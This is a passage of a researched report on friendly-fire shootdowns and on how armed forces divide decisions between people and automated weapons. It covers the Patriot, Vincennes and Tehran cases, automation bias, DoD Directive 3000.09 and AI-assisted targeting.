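3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.
4. When the launchers came off standby, the computer fired the first one available.
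5. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found White's jet.

Only standby kept the computer from firing, so the order to lift it had the same effect as an order to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would not have caused a launch by itself, because an operator would still have had to approve it. The commanders had added a pause without requiring anyone to make a separate decision to fire when it ended.

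Central Command's summary of its investigation gives a different account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and the command post all mistook the jet itself for a missile. Each site's report made the others more confident, and the command post then ordered the launch. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's copy of a 2004 NBC story, quotes the summary as saying that the command post ordered a battery "to launch status" and violated the procedures for doing so, which is fairly close to Hawley's version. A 2019 Center for Naval Analyses study, cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, describes an operator who approved the computer's recommendation without checking it.

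Whichever version is right, people acted on a false identification that seemed to have been confirmed. The second report may have been very weak evidence, because the same interference could have caused the same mistake on both batteries' radars.

The Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered this judgment hindsight, and Central Command eventually said it would discipline nobody. White had less than ten seconds to evade the missiles after he saw them launch, according to his father.

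### Why a rare mistake was still too common

Patriot mistook very few aircraft for missiles. Brookings cites a Defense Science Board finding that in the first 30 days of the war there were 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter. Patriot mistakenly shot down two aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. But because there were so few real missiles, those two mistakes made up 18% of all engagements.

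As with nuclear alarms, this affects how far an operator should trust a warning. Suppose the computer mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and recognises every real missile. Over 41,000 flights it would give about four false warnings and nine true ones, so almost a third of its warnings would be wrong. This is only an illustration, because many of those flights never came near a Patriot battery. Hawley describes Patriot's culture as "trust the system without question", and a crew that had learned to do so would have had no reason to expect so many false warnings.

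The Army later told crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. Crews can still engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically, and usually do. The rule might not have saved either aircraft in 2003, because the computer classifies each object and had misclassified both. Hawley reports similar mistakes in later tests, especially when crews faced situations they had not trained for.

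### Two airliners

People have also made this kind of mistake with less automation. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The Pentagon's investigation found that Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat.

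The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing at a normal speed and transmitting a civilian code. But sailors reported that it was an F-14 fighter, and then that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. The investigators thought an operator had probably picked up a military code from a different aircraft, because he had left his equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas. They attributed the reports of a descent to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people under attack fitted the evidence to the attack they expected. Another explanation is that Aegis had reassigned the airliner's old track number to a distant Navy jet that was descending.

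Aegis had the evidence that the aircraft was an airliner, but the sailors had to read the altitude figures, notice that they were rising, and decide what the aircraft was. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and that the crew rejected this.

*Vincennes* radioed seven warnings on a military distress frequency that the airliner could not receive, and three on the civilian one. The civilian warnings described an unidentified aircraft by its position and speed but not its transponder code, so the pilots may not have realised they were being warned. The captain of USS *Sides*, a frigate nearby, had already concluded that the aircraft was no threat.

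On 8 January 2020, Ukraine International Flight 752 left Tehran a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. Iranian air defence crews were expecting retaliation, but the government had not closed the airspace to airliners. A crew with a Tor short-range missile system shot the aircraft down and killed all 176 people on board.

Iran's investigators said the crew had moved the system that night and failed to realign it, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching from the southwest. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without the required approval, then fired a second missile about 30 seconds later. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the force responsible, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. The investigators'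 timeline gives about 45 seconds between detection and the first launch. Canadian investigators found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, but they considered Iran's explanation incomplete.

### Would more seconds have helped?

| Aircraft | Time to decide | What the crew had to go on | What failed between people | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | A missile symbol and no IFF reply | The battery had no direct link to headquarters | 2 |
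| F/A-18, 2003 | Not established | A false missile track that a second battery seemed to confirm | An order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire | 1 |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | A correct track that sailors misread | Most warnings went out on a frequency the pilots could not hear | 290 |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | About 45 seconds | A track with the wrong bearing | The operator's report did not reach the coordination centre | 176 |

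The Tornado is the clearest case for more time, because its flight path was about to change in a way the computer would probably have recognised.

Rogers had nearly four times as long as the Patriot crew, but his team's understanding got worse as the minutes passed. Each new report supported the wrong belief, and waiting seemed more dangerous as the aircraft came closer. The aircraft was less than two minutes from passing overhead when he fired. Another 30 seconds would have helped only if someone had used them to read the altitude again.

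The Tor operator could have watched his screen for another minute and still not discovered that his system's north was misaligned. He needed an answer from the coordination centre, or a clear rule not to fire without one. The government could have prevented the shootdown by grounding civilian flights hours earlier.

The F/A-18 case is the most direct example of commanders adding time and getting little from it. They had arranged a second look, but the people taking it had the same track and the same reports, and they misunderstood what their order would do. Extra seconds seem to help when better evidence arrives in that time, or when someone knows to make a quick check.

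### Watching, understanding and taking over

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep Patriot crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists have studied such boredom since the Second World War, when radar operators missed submarines late in their watches.

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small, regular jumps, and press a key on the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that. This suggests that crews should take short watches, though these would not eliminate misses.

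A lapse in vigilance explains what happened to USS *Stark* better than it explains the Patriot shootdowns. The *Stark*'s crew were slow to notice the Iraqi aircraft's turn. The Patriot crews did notice the missile symbols, but had trouble working out what they actually represented.

Psychologists call this wider understanding situational awareness. Hawley uses a definition from Mica Endsley and colleagues that divides it into three stages: perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. On *Vincennes*, someone had to perceive the airliner's altitude, understand from successive readings that it was climbing, and project that it would pass over the ship. A mistake at the first stage causes mistakes at the other two, however long the person thinks.

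A supervisor who has followed the situation for the past hour only needs to update their picture of it when the alarm sounds, while one who has left the work to the machine has to build that picture from nothing. Hawley argues that automation makes the second case more common because operators have less to do from moment to moment, so they lose track of events and, over the years, lose some of their skill. The Army made this worse by moving people to other jobs before they had become really good at the work. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules.

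Researchers have used automated cars to measure how long people take to get back into a task. The car sounds an alarm, and the driver, who may have been reading or using a phone, has to take over.

- Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. The average time to take over was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual studies ranged from under one second to almost 20.
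- Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let drivers choose their own moment when there was no emergency. They took between about two and 26 seconds.
- Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, gave drivers either five or seven seconds before they would hit an obstacle. With five seconds, drivers reacted faster but generally drove worse.
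- Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed people short videos of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Their placing of the cars stopped improving after seven to 12 seconds of viewing, but their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

A driver can press a pedal or grasp the wheel much faster than they can understand the traffic. The same is probably true at a missile console. The five-second minimum delay that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes would be long enough to press a button but may be too short to find out whether the computer is wrong.

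The exact figures for drivers do not apply to missile crews. Missile crews train together and are supposed to be watching, so they should respond faster than a driver looking at a phone. But drivers can see the obstacle through the windscreen, while a missile crew sees a symbol showing a computer's interpretation. Drivers can also usually brake when they are unsure, and braking is often safe. A missile crew has no similarly safe option, because firing may kill a friendly pilot and holding fire may get the crew killed.

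Hawley still thinks automation is necessary against a saturation attack. He recommends training crews on difficult cases so that they learn in which situations the system fails. The Defense Science Board similarly wanted Patriot exercises to include "unbriefed surprises".

### Do soldiers trust the computer too much?

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine has not raised an alarm. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students for both errors in a simple flight simulation. When the computer failed to point out an event that was visible on the gauges, students using it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, about two thirds followed it even though the gauges contradicted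 it.

Until recently there was little evidence about soldiers. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from nine countries, who had done the same test in 2022. To match the cadets, the public group included only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

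Participants had to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

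In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. The advice was correct in about half of those rounds, so the risk when the AI was wrong was higher. The researchers estimated that risk at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser (8.5%) as for one still in testing (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between them.

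The paper also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds respectively. These figures probably overstate how much either group distrusted the AI. The number of rounds analyzed is almost exactly what one would expect if the analysis included every easier round with AI advice, even those where the participant already agreed with the AI. If so, many of the "rejections" came from people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

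The result on automation bias is more convincing, but it does not establish that military training caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. Someone who can recognise the aircraft has good reason to ignore bad advice. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove its cause.

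The experiment was also easier than a Patriot crew's job in one respect, because participants formed their own opinion before they received any advice, whereas a Patriot crew saw the computer's classification first. Nobody in the experiment was in danger, and the experiment could not measure what happens when a machine fails to raise an alarm. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more of these mistakes with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators of a better missile defence computer may therefore need to be more sceptical, although they would have fewer opportunities to learn to be.

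### Friendly fire since 2024

In the best-documented recent case, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down one American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another in December 2024. Much of what went wrong happened before the captain had to decide. Seck, in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that people on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the ship's team had labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the engagements because a helicopter was landing, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems, according to The War Zone.

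The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. It also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The Navy blamed a lack of joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that sailors did not challenge the captain firmly enough (U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025)).

The crew of the second jet made better use of their time. They had seen the first jet explode and could see the missile turning towards them, so they knew what was happening. The pilot accelerated and decided to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and they landed safely.

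Much less public information is available about two cases from 2026. In one, late on 1 March, Washington time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during the war with Iran. Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time, and all six aircrew ejected safely, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). The statement does not establish whether a person or a computer misidentified the fighters.

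On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later the military said the cause was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026)). Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) also attributes the finding of friendly fire to Central Command. "Incorrect targeting" could mean a pilot's mistake, a faulty data link or a wrong label that someone else had assigned to the F-16, and each would need a different fix.

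## Dividing control between people and machines in advance

A crew with 15 seconds to respond to a missile has no time to discuss who should decide. Officers, engineers and officials therefore settle beforehand how much the computer may do, where and when it may do it, and what happens if nobody answers. Eisenhower made this kind of decision when he delegated nuclear authority in advance.

### Levels and stages of automation

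In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at MIT who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, ranked ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. In the version that Sheridan published with two colleagues in 2000, the levels are roughly these:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
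5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

A system with a human in the loop works at level 5 or below, and one with a human on the loop works at level 6. From level 7 upwards, nobody can stop an action under way. At level 7 the person at least learns of the action at once and can switch the system off before the next one. Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles, works at about level 7.

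In their 2000 paper, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens also divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set a different level for each stage. On a destroyer whose captain approves every shot, the radar searches by itself, and the computer builds the tracks and suggests what each one is. Once the captain approves, the computer launches and guides the interceptor. The third stage, choosing an action, is at level 5, and the other three are more automated.

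A captain can therefore be in the loop and still have little control. The captain of USS *Gettysburg* chose to fire in December 2024, but the mistake had already happened at the analysis stage. When armed forces promise to keep a human in the loop, the promise usually covers only the third stage.

Parasuraman and his colleagues advised designers to look first at how automation affects its users, including their workload, awareness and skills, and then at how reliable the machine is and how serious its mistakes would be. They were wary of automating high-risk decisions but accepted it where a person could not respond in time, as when a nuclear reactor shuts itself down in an emergency. Shutting down a reactor by mistake is expensive but safe, so the example does not apply easily to a weapon that might hit an airliner.

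In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the Defense Department stop relying on scales like the ten levels, because they drew attention to the computer and away from how well people and the computer worked together. The four stages seem more useful than the ten levels for understanding accidents, since they help to identify the stage at which the mistake happened.

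### The settings a commander can choose

In practice, commanders choose from a smaller set of controls. They decide whether the computer needs approval or only allows a veto, and how long it waits. They can also limit what it may fire at without asking:

- A limit on area keeps the weapon from firing outside a certain zone, or into a corridor that airliners use.
- A limit on time turns automatic fire off after an hour, say, unless someone renews it.
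- A limit on target type restricts automatic fire to objects that match a description, such as a minimum speed and a maximum height.

Suppose the commander of a harbour's air defences allows automatic fire only at objects that come in from the sea, fly below 300 metres and travel faster than 250 metres a second (the limits are invented). Many cruise missiles fit that description, and a climbing airliner does not. The height and speed limits would still work if a crew had misaligned its equipment, as the Tor crew in Tehran had in 2020, because that error changed the airliner's bearing but not its height. But a drone flying at 50 metres a second would also fall outside the limits, so the crew would have to deal with such drones by hand. An enemy who learned the limits could design an attack that fell outside them.

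As the alert rises, commanders can also change the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when their forces may fire and who may give the order. American and NATO air defences commonly use three settings. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Going from tight to free therefore lets crews fire at an unidentified aircraft, which may be a friendly one with a broken transponder.

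The decision to change a setting can also come too late or go wrong. *Stark*'s gun was still in standby when the missiles hit. In 2003 an American officer took Patriot launchers off standby without realising that the computer would then fire.

### When should the machine decide?

An invented example shows what a commander should consider before handing a decision to a machine. The machine misses 2% of hostile tracks and fires on 1% of harmless ones. A person with 15 seconds to decide misses 10% of hostile tracks, counting late decisions as misses, and fires on 0.2% of harmless ones.

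The machine makes 80 fewer errors than the person per 1,000 hostile tracks, but eight more per 1,000 harmless ones. Its advantage on one hostile track therefore offsets its disadvantage on ten harmless ones. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the machine does better when more than one track in 11, or about 9%, is hostile.

During a missile attack, 90% of the tracks might be hostile. Out of 10,000 tracks, the machine would make 190 errors and the person would make 902. On a routine patrol near an airport, where perhaps 1% are hostile, the machine would make 101 errors out of 10,000 and the person would make about 30. Nearly all the machine's errors on the patrol would be shots at harmless aircraft.

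The two errors rarely cost the same. If *k* is the cost of a shot at something harmless divided by the cost of a miss:

share of hostile tracks above which the machine does better = *k* ÷ (*k* + 10)

If shooting at a harmless aircraft is ten times as bad as missing a hostile one, the threshold rises from 9% to 50%. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 91%, and the person should decide even in the missile attack. If missing a hostile aircraft is ten times as bad as shooting at a harmless one, perhaps because no crewed aircraft are nearby and a mistaken shot would waste only an interceptor, the threshold falls to about 1%.

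More time also raises the threshold above which the machine does better. Suppose a radar aircraft gives the person a full minute to decide, and they then miss 3% of hostile tracks instead of 10%. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the threshold is about 44%. Earlier detection can therefore be a reason to return a decision to a person.

A commander can also combine the two. Suppose the person runs out of time on 8% of all tracks, and that this accounts for most of the 10% they miss. When time runs out, the machine holds fire if it needs the person's approval, but fires if the person has only a veto.

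| Who decides | Errors per 10,000 tracks, 90% hostile | Errors per 10,000 tracks, 1% hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 190 | 101 |
| Person alone | 902 | 30 |
| Machine selects, person approves | 1,062 | 12 |
| Machine selects, person can veto | 357 | 12 |

On the patrol, either combination of person and machine does better than the machine or the person alone. In the attack, the machine does best alone because the person mostly adds delay and mistaken vetoes.

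But the last two rows assume that the person and the machine make mistakes independently. The Patriot crews of 2003 worked from the computer's own classification. If the person on the patrol accepts whatever the machine reports, the veto prevents no errors and their number goes back up to 101. The person's check helps only if it draws on other information, such as a radio call or a flight schedule.

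The commander also has to correctly estimate what share of tracks are hostile. That share can be low even when an attack seems likely, as it did on the night of the Tehran shootdown, when airliners were still taking off. A government can raise the share by closing the airspace to airliners, which makes it much safer to let crews or computers fire quickly.

### The American rule and its exemption for fast attacks

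The main American policy on these choices is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force, but it does not define "appropriate". It does not require a human in the loop, although people often assume that it does.

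It does define three kinds of system. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human help. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but operators can step in and end an engagement, which amounts to a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but "all aircraft of this model" does not. A weapon sent to attack any tank of a certain type is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the type.

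The weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt the operator for more instructions. Its controls must show clearly which actions the operator needs to take and which the system will take by itself. Such a display might have saved Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot who died when the Patriot launchers came off standby.

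Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development starts, and again before the armed forces can use them. They check, among other things, that the weapon leaves room for human judgment, that its designers have accounted for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people in them against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption covers only the use of these systems against "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people. Phalanx and the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis appear to qualify. Exempt systems still need testing, trained operators and a legal review, and officials must record why the exemption applies. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense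 can waive the review for urgent military need. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable AI provisions of the defence act for fiscal year 2026.

The exemption makes sense for a ship under missile attack, because most of the fast objects heading for it are hostile and a mistaken shot usually destroys nothing of value. But the exemption depends on the weapon's purpose, and the invented example suggests that other air traffic nearby matters at least as much. A Patriot battery beside a busy air base qualifies because it is defending people against fast attacks, even on a day when nearly every track is a friendly jet. The directive has no separate provision for crewed aircraft that a computer mistakes for missiles.

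It is also unclear what supervision means in the fastest cases. Operators must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but nobody can do that within an engagement that lasts half a second. The requirement works better for a series of engagements, where an operator who sees one bad shot can prevent the next.

### Permission in advance or exceptions case by case

The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 to set limits for its own department. In the winter of 2025–26, its officials argued with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, about whether a supplier could also set limits. Anthropic did not allow the government to use its models for autonomous weapons or for surveillance of US citizens.

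In early December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to imagine that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them. He asked whether the company would refuse to help because of its rule on autonomous weapons. Michael later described a version in which the country had 90 seconds to respond.

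The two sides disagree about Amodei's answer. According to people familiar with the administration, he said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every version of the contract the company had proposed would have let its models support missile defence. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence, and Amodei repeated on 24 February 2026 that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

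The contract drafts would be better evidence than either side's memory of the conversation. Both accounts could be partly true if Amodei offered an exception for missile defence and suggested a call about anything the exception did not cover.

If officers really had to call the company, the arrangement could not work. A call that took three minutes would end 90 seconds after the missile arrived. An exception already in the contract would cause no delay, and officers could rely on it like any other standing permission. So the two sides may have been closer on missile defence than they seemed in the quarrel.

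They disagreed much more about cases that nobody had thought of. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the models for "all lawful uses", so that officers would never have to interpret a company's policy under fire. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," a Pentagon official told Albergotti. Suppose explosive drone boats attacked a port, and the contract allowed "missile defense and similar uses". An officer with a minute to respond would first have to work out whether defending against boats was similar enough to missile defense.

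Permission for any lawful use restricts the department only as much as the law and its own policies do, and the department can rewrite those policies. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The company knows its models' weaknesses better than most of its customers do, which is a reason to listen to it before deployment but does little to justify giving it a role during an attack.

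At the February meeting, the Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to accept its terms. A senior official threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The official also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would keep its products out of government work. Anthropic refused the terms. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls the Pentagon's treatment of the company in February and March "unprecedented coercive actions". A legal battle followed.

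President Trump then made the government's position a general rule in a memorandum of 5 June 2026. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) reports that agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Contracts must also stop suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, and commanders remain personally accountable for meeting the memorandum's obligations, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A supplier able to disable a missile defence system would hold a veto that the crew could not see, so there is a good case for removing that power. But removing it also takes away an outside check, and the limits on government use of AI now depend more heavily on what the Pentagon and Congress write.

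### Congress tries to define human judgment

The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, so the 2023 rules may not last much longer. Meanwhile, on 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would turn much of the directive into law. A future defence secretary could not then change those provisions simply by signing a new directive.

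The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added requirements. According to Liang, a weapon would have to let operators supervise it, step in or end an engagement, and fall back on manual control if something failed. It would also have to give them enough data to monitor it, and keep a record of how it selected its targets. These requirements are more concrete than the directive's, although the committee did not specify how many seconds the weapon must give an operator to step in.

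Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) adds that the bill would set up a central repository for incident reports, including near misses as well as failures. This may be the most useful part, because a commander can't compare a machine with a person without knowing how often each makes mistakes, and accidents alone are too rare to show that. After Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, a record of the targeting data could have helped investigators determine whether a person or a computer had made the mistake.

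The committee also wanted to ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It did not adopt a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting too, so AI could still have shaped the options a president chooses from. Another section would have the Pentagon study whether relying on AI weakens soldiers' essential skills, the problem Hawley described in Patriot crews.

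Otherwise the committee largely favoured autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them. It relied on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that they work in realistic conditions, but the department's budget request would have cut that office's funding by two thirds. The standards may not change much if nobody has the staff to test whether weapons meet them. The House committee's version, approved five days earlier, was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon.

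The final bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Its titles on procurement and research address autonomy narrowly, including through standards for autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. No section heading in those titles mentions human judgment, but this does not show whether the Senate's rules survived, because the committee had put them in a much later part of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026).

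### Command by intent

Some researchers think "control" is the wrong goal. In debates about autonomous weapons, many people have called for "meaningful human control", though they have never agreed on what it means. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase assumes fairly simple machines and a commander who micromanages them. They propose "meaningful human command", under which people would treat capable machines more as officers treat subordinates.

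Their model is mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army and which NATO has adopted as its philosophy of command. The commander explains the operation's purpose, the outcome wanted and how much risk is acceptable, sets rules and constraints, and lets subordinates decide how to do it. The core of the order is the commander's intent, which Australian doctrine describes as a short statement of purpose, method and end state.

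The main advantage of command by intent in a fast crisis is that subordinates do not have to ask for approval. In another invented example, armed drone boats are guarding a harbour that attackers will reach in 30 seconds. If every shot needs approval over a radio link that takes 40 seconds, the approval comes ten seconds too late. Under command by intent, the commander would have told the boats beforehand to protect the fuel pier, to stay within two kilometres of it, and to accept the loss of two boats before risking a shot near the ferry route. The boats could then respond at once, even if the enemy had jammed the link.

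One objection is that mission command depends on a subordinate who understands what the commander wants and can tell when an order no longer serves it. Stanislav Petrov could doubt the satellite warning in 1983 because he had his own idea of what a real attack would look like. A machine given only a threshold for reporting launches would have reported the five missiles. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this problem, answering "yes and no" to several principles of mission command when they compare them with what machines can do.

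Trust is another difficulty. Australian doctrine bases it on shared confidence and on competence at the assigned task, and officers build it by training with people and learning their strengths and mistakes. But an officer who has seen a machine perform well in a hundred exercises may still not know what it will do with an unfamiliar object. A commander can also question or discipline a lieutenant afterwards, but with a machine, the commander may end up responsible for a choice they did not make and could not have predicted.

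Supporters of tighter control want people to judge each attack and its surroundings. Since 2021, for example, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of autonomous weapons, partly so that a person can still judge a specific attack.

Human subordinates can also misunderstand their commander's intent. The Soviet officers who shot down the U-2 over Cuba were carrying out their mission to defend the island, but they made it harder for Khrushchev to end the crisis. Local initiative is most dangerous when the commander's purpose depends on negotiations that the subordinate cannot see. A machine guarding a harbour would be in the same position if its government had agreed to a ceasefire five minutes earlier and its communications link was down.

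For engagements that last seconds, command by intent and direct control may differ little in practice. Today's missile defences cannot act on a stated purpose, so officers have to translate their intent into areas, times and types of target. Directive 3000.09 already requires a weapon to stay within the time and area its commander intended. More capable AI could follow a broader instruction, such as protecting the pier without endangering the ferry. That instruction would cover more unforeseen situations but be harder to test. Engineers can check whether a boat stops at a two-kilometre line by sending it there, but they would need to stage a great many attacks to find out how it balances protecting the pier against keeping the ferry safe.

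## Decisions made faster by choice: AI in targeting and planning

An incoming missile forces a ship's crew to hurry. In a planned attack, the attacker chooses when to strike, and therefore how long to spend checking the target. One way to tell forced speed from chosen speed is to ask what would happen if the decision took five more minutes. The ship's crew could die, while a headquarters planning to bomb a warehouse would usually just fall behind schedule.

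Armed forces want to plan attacks quickly because speed lets them hit more targets and gives the enemy less time to react. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* reports that early in 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, borrowed Elon Musk's advice to "accelerate like hell" when he spoke about bringing AI into the armed forces.

### Which steps AI shortens

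A planned strike has roughly five steps. Staff find a possible target, identify it, assess how many civilians an attack might harm, get approval, and attack. Decision-support software, which sorts information and recommends actions to a person, can help with all five. The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map.

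Most of the figures below come from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS. The time taken to pass on a target comes from Republic World, which describes a series of US Army exercises that began in 2020.

| Step | What the software does | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Marks possible targets in images and video | One analyst would have needed 85 years to review a day's images from a single satellite company |
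| Identify | Shows what different sensors have picked up at the same place | Analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it |
| Assess civilian harm | Can show where civilians are, if the data include them | No figure |
| Approve | Presents the target to a person | No figure |
| Attack | Ranks the available weapons and sends the target to the unit that will fire | One system does the work of eight or nine; passing on a target takes under a minute instead of over 12 hours |

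Most of this time is saved in collecting and passing on information. CSIS gives no figure for the two steps in which someone must judge whether the attack would be lawful.

The 97% estimate is from Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director. It leaves less than two minutes of analysis in an hour's work. If software collects the data, an analyst can spend nearly the whole hour on one target, or keep spending two minutes on each and get through about 30. Both count as faster analysis, but only the first gives the analyst more time to think about each target.

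In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in an Army corps using Maven matched a celebrated targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. But the comparison leaves out how often the targets were correct, and CSIS relied partly on unpublished documents from Palantir. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified 60% of tanks, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's score fell to 30% in snow. The system has improved a great deal since, but recognising a tank is easier than finding out whether a building is still a barracks.

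### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS says they could have managed before Maven.

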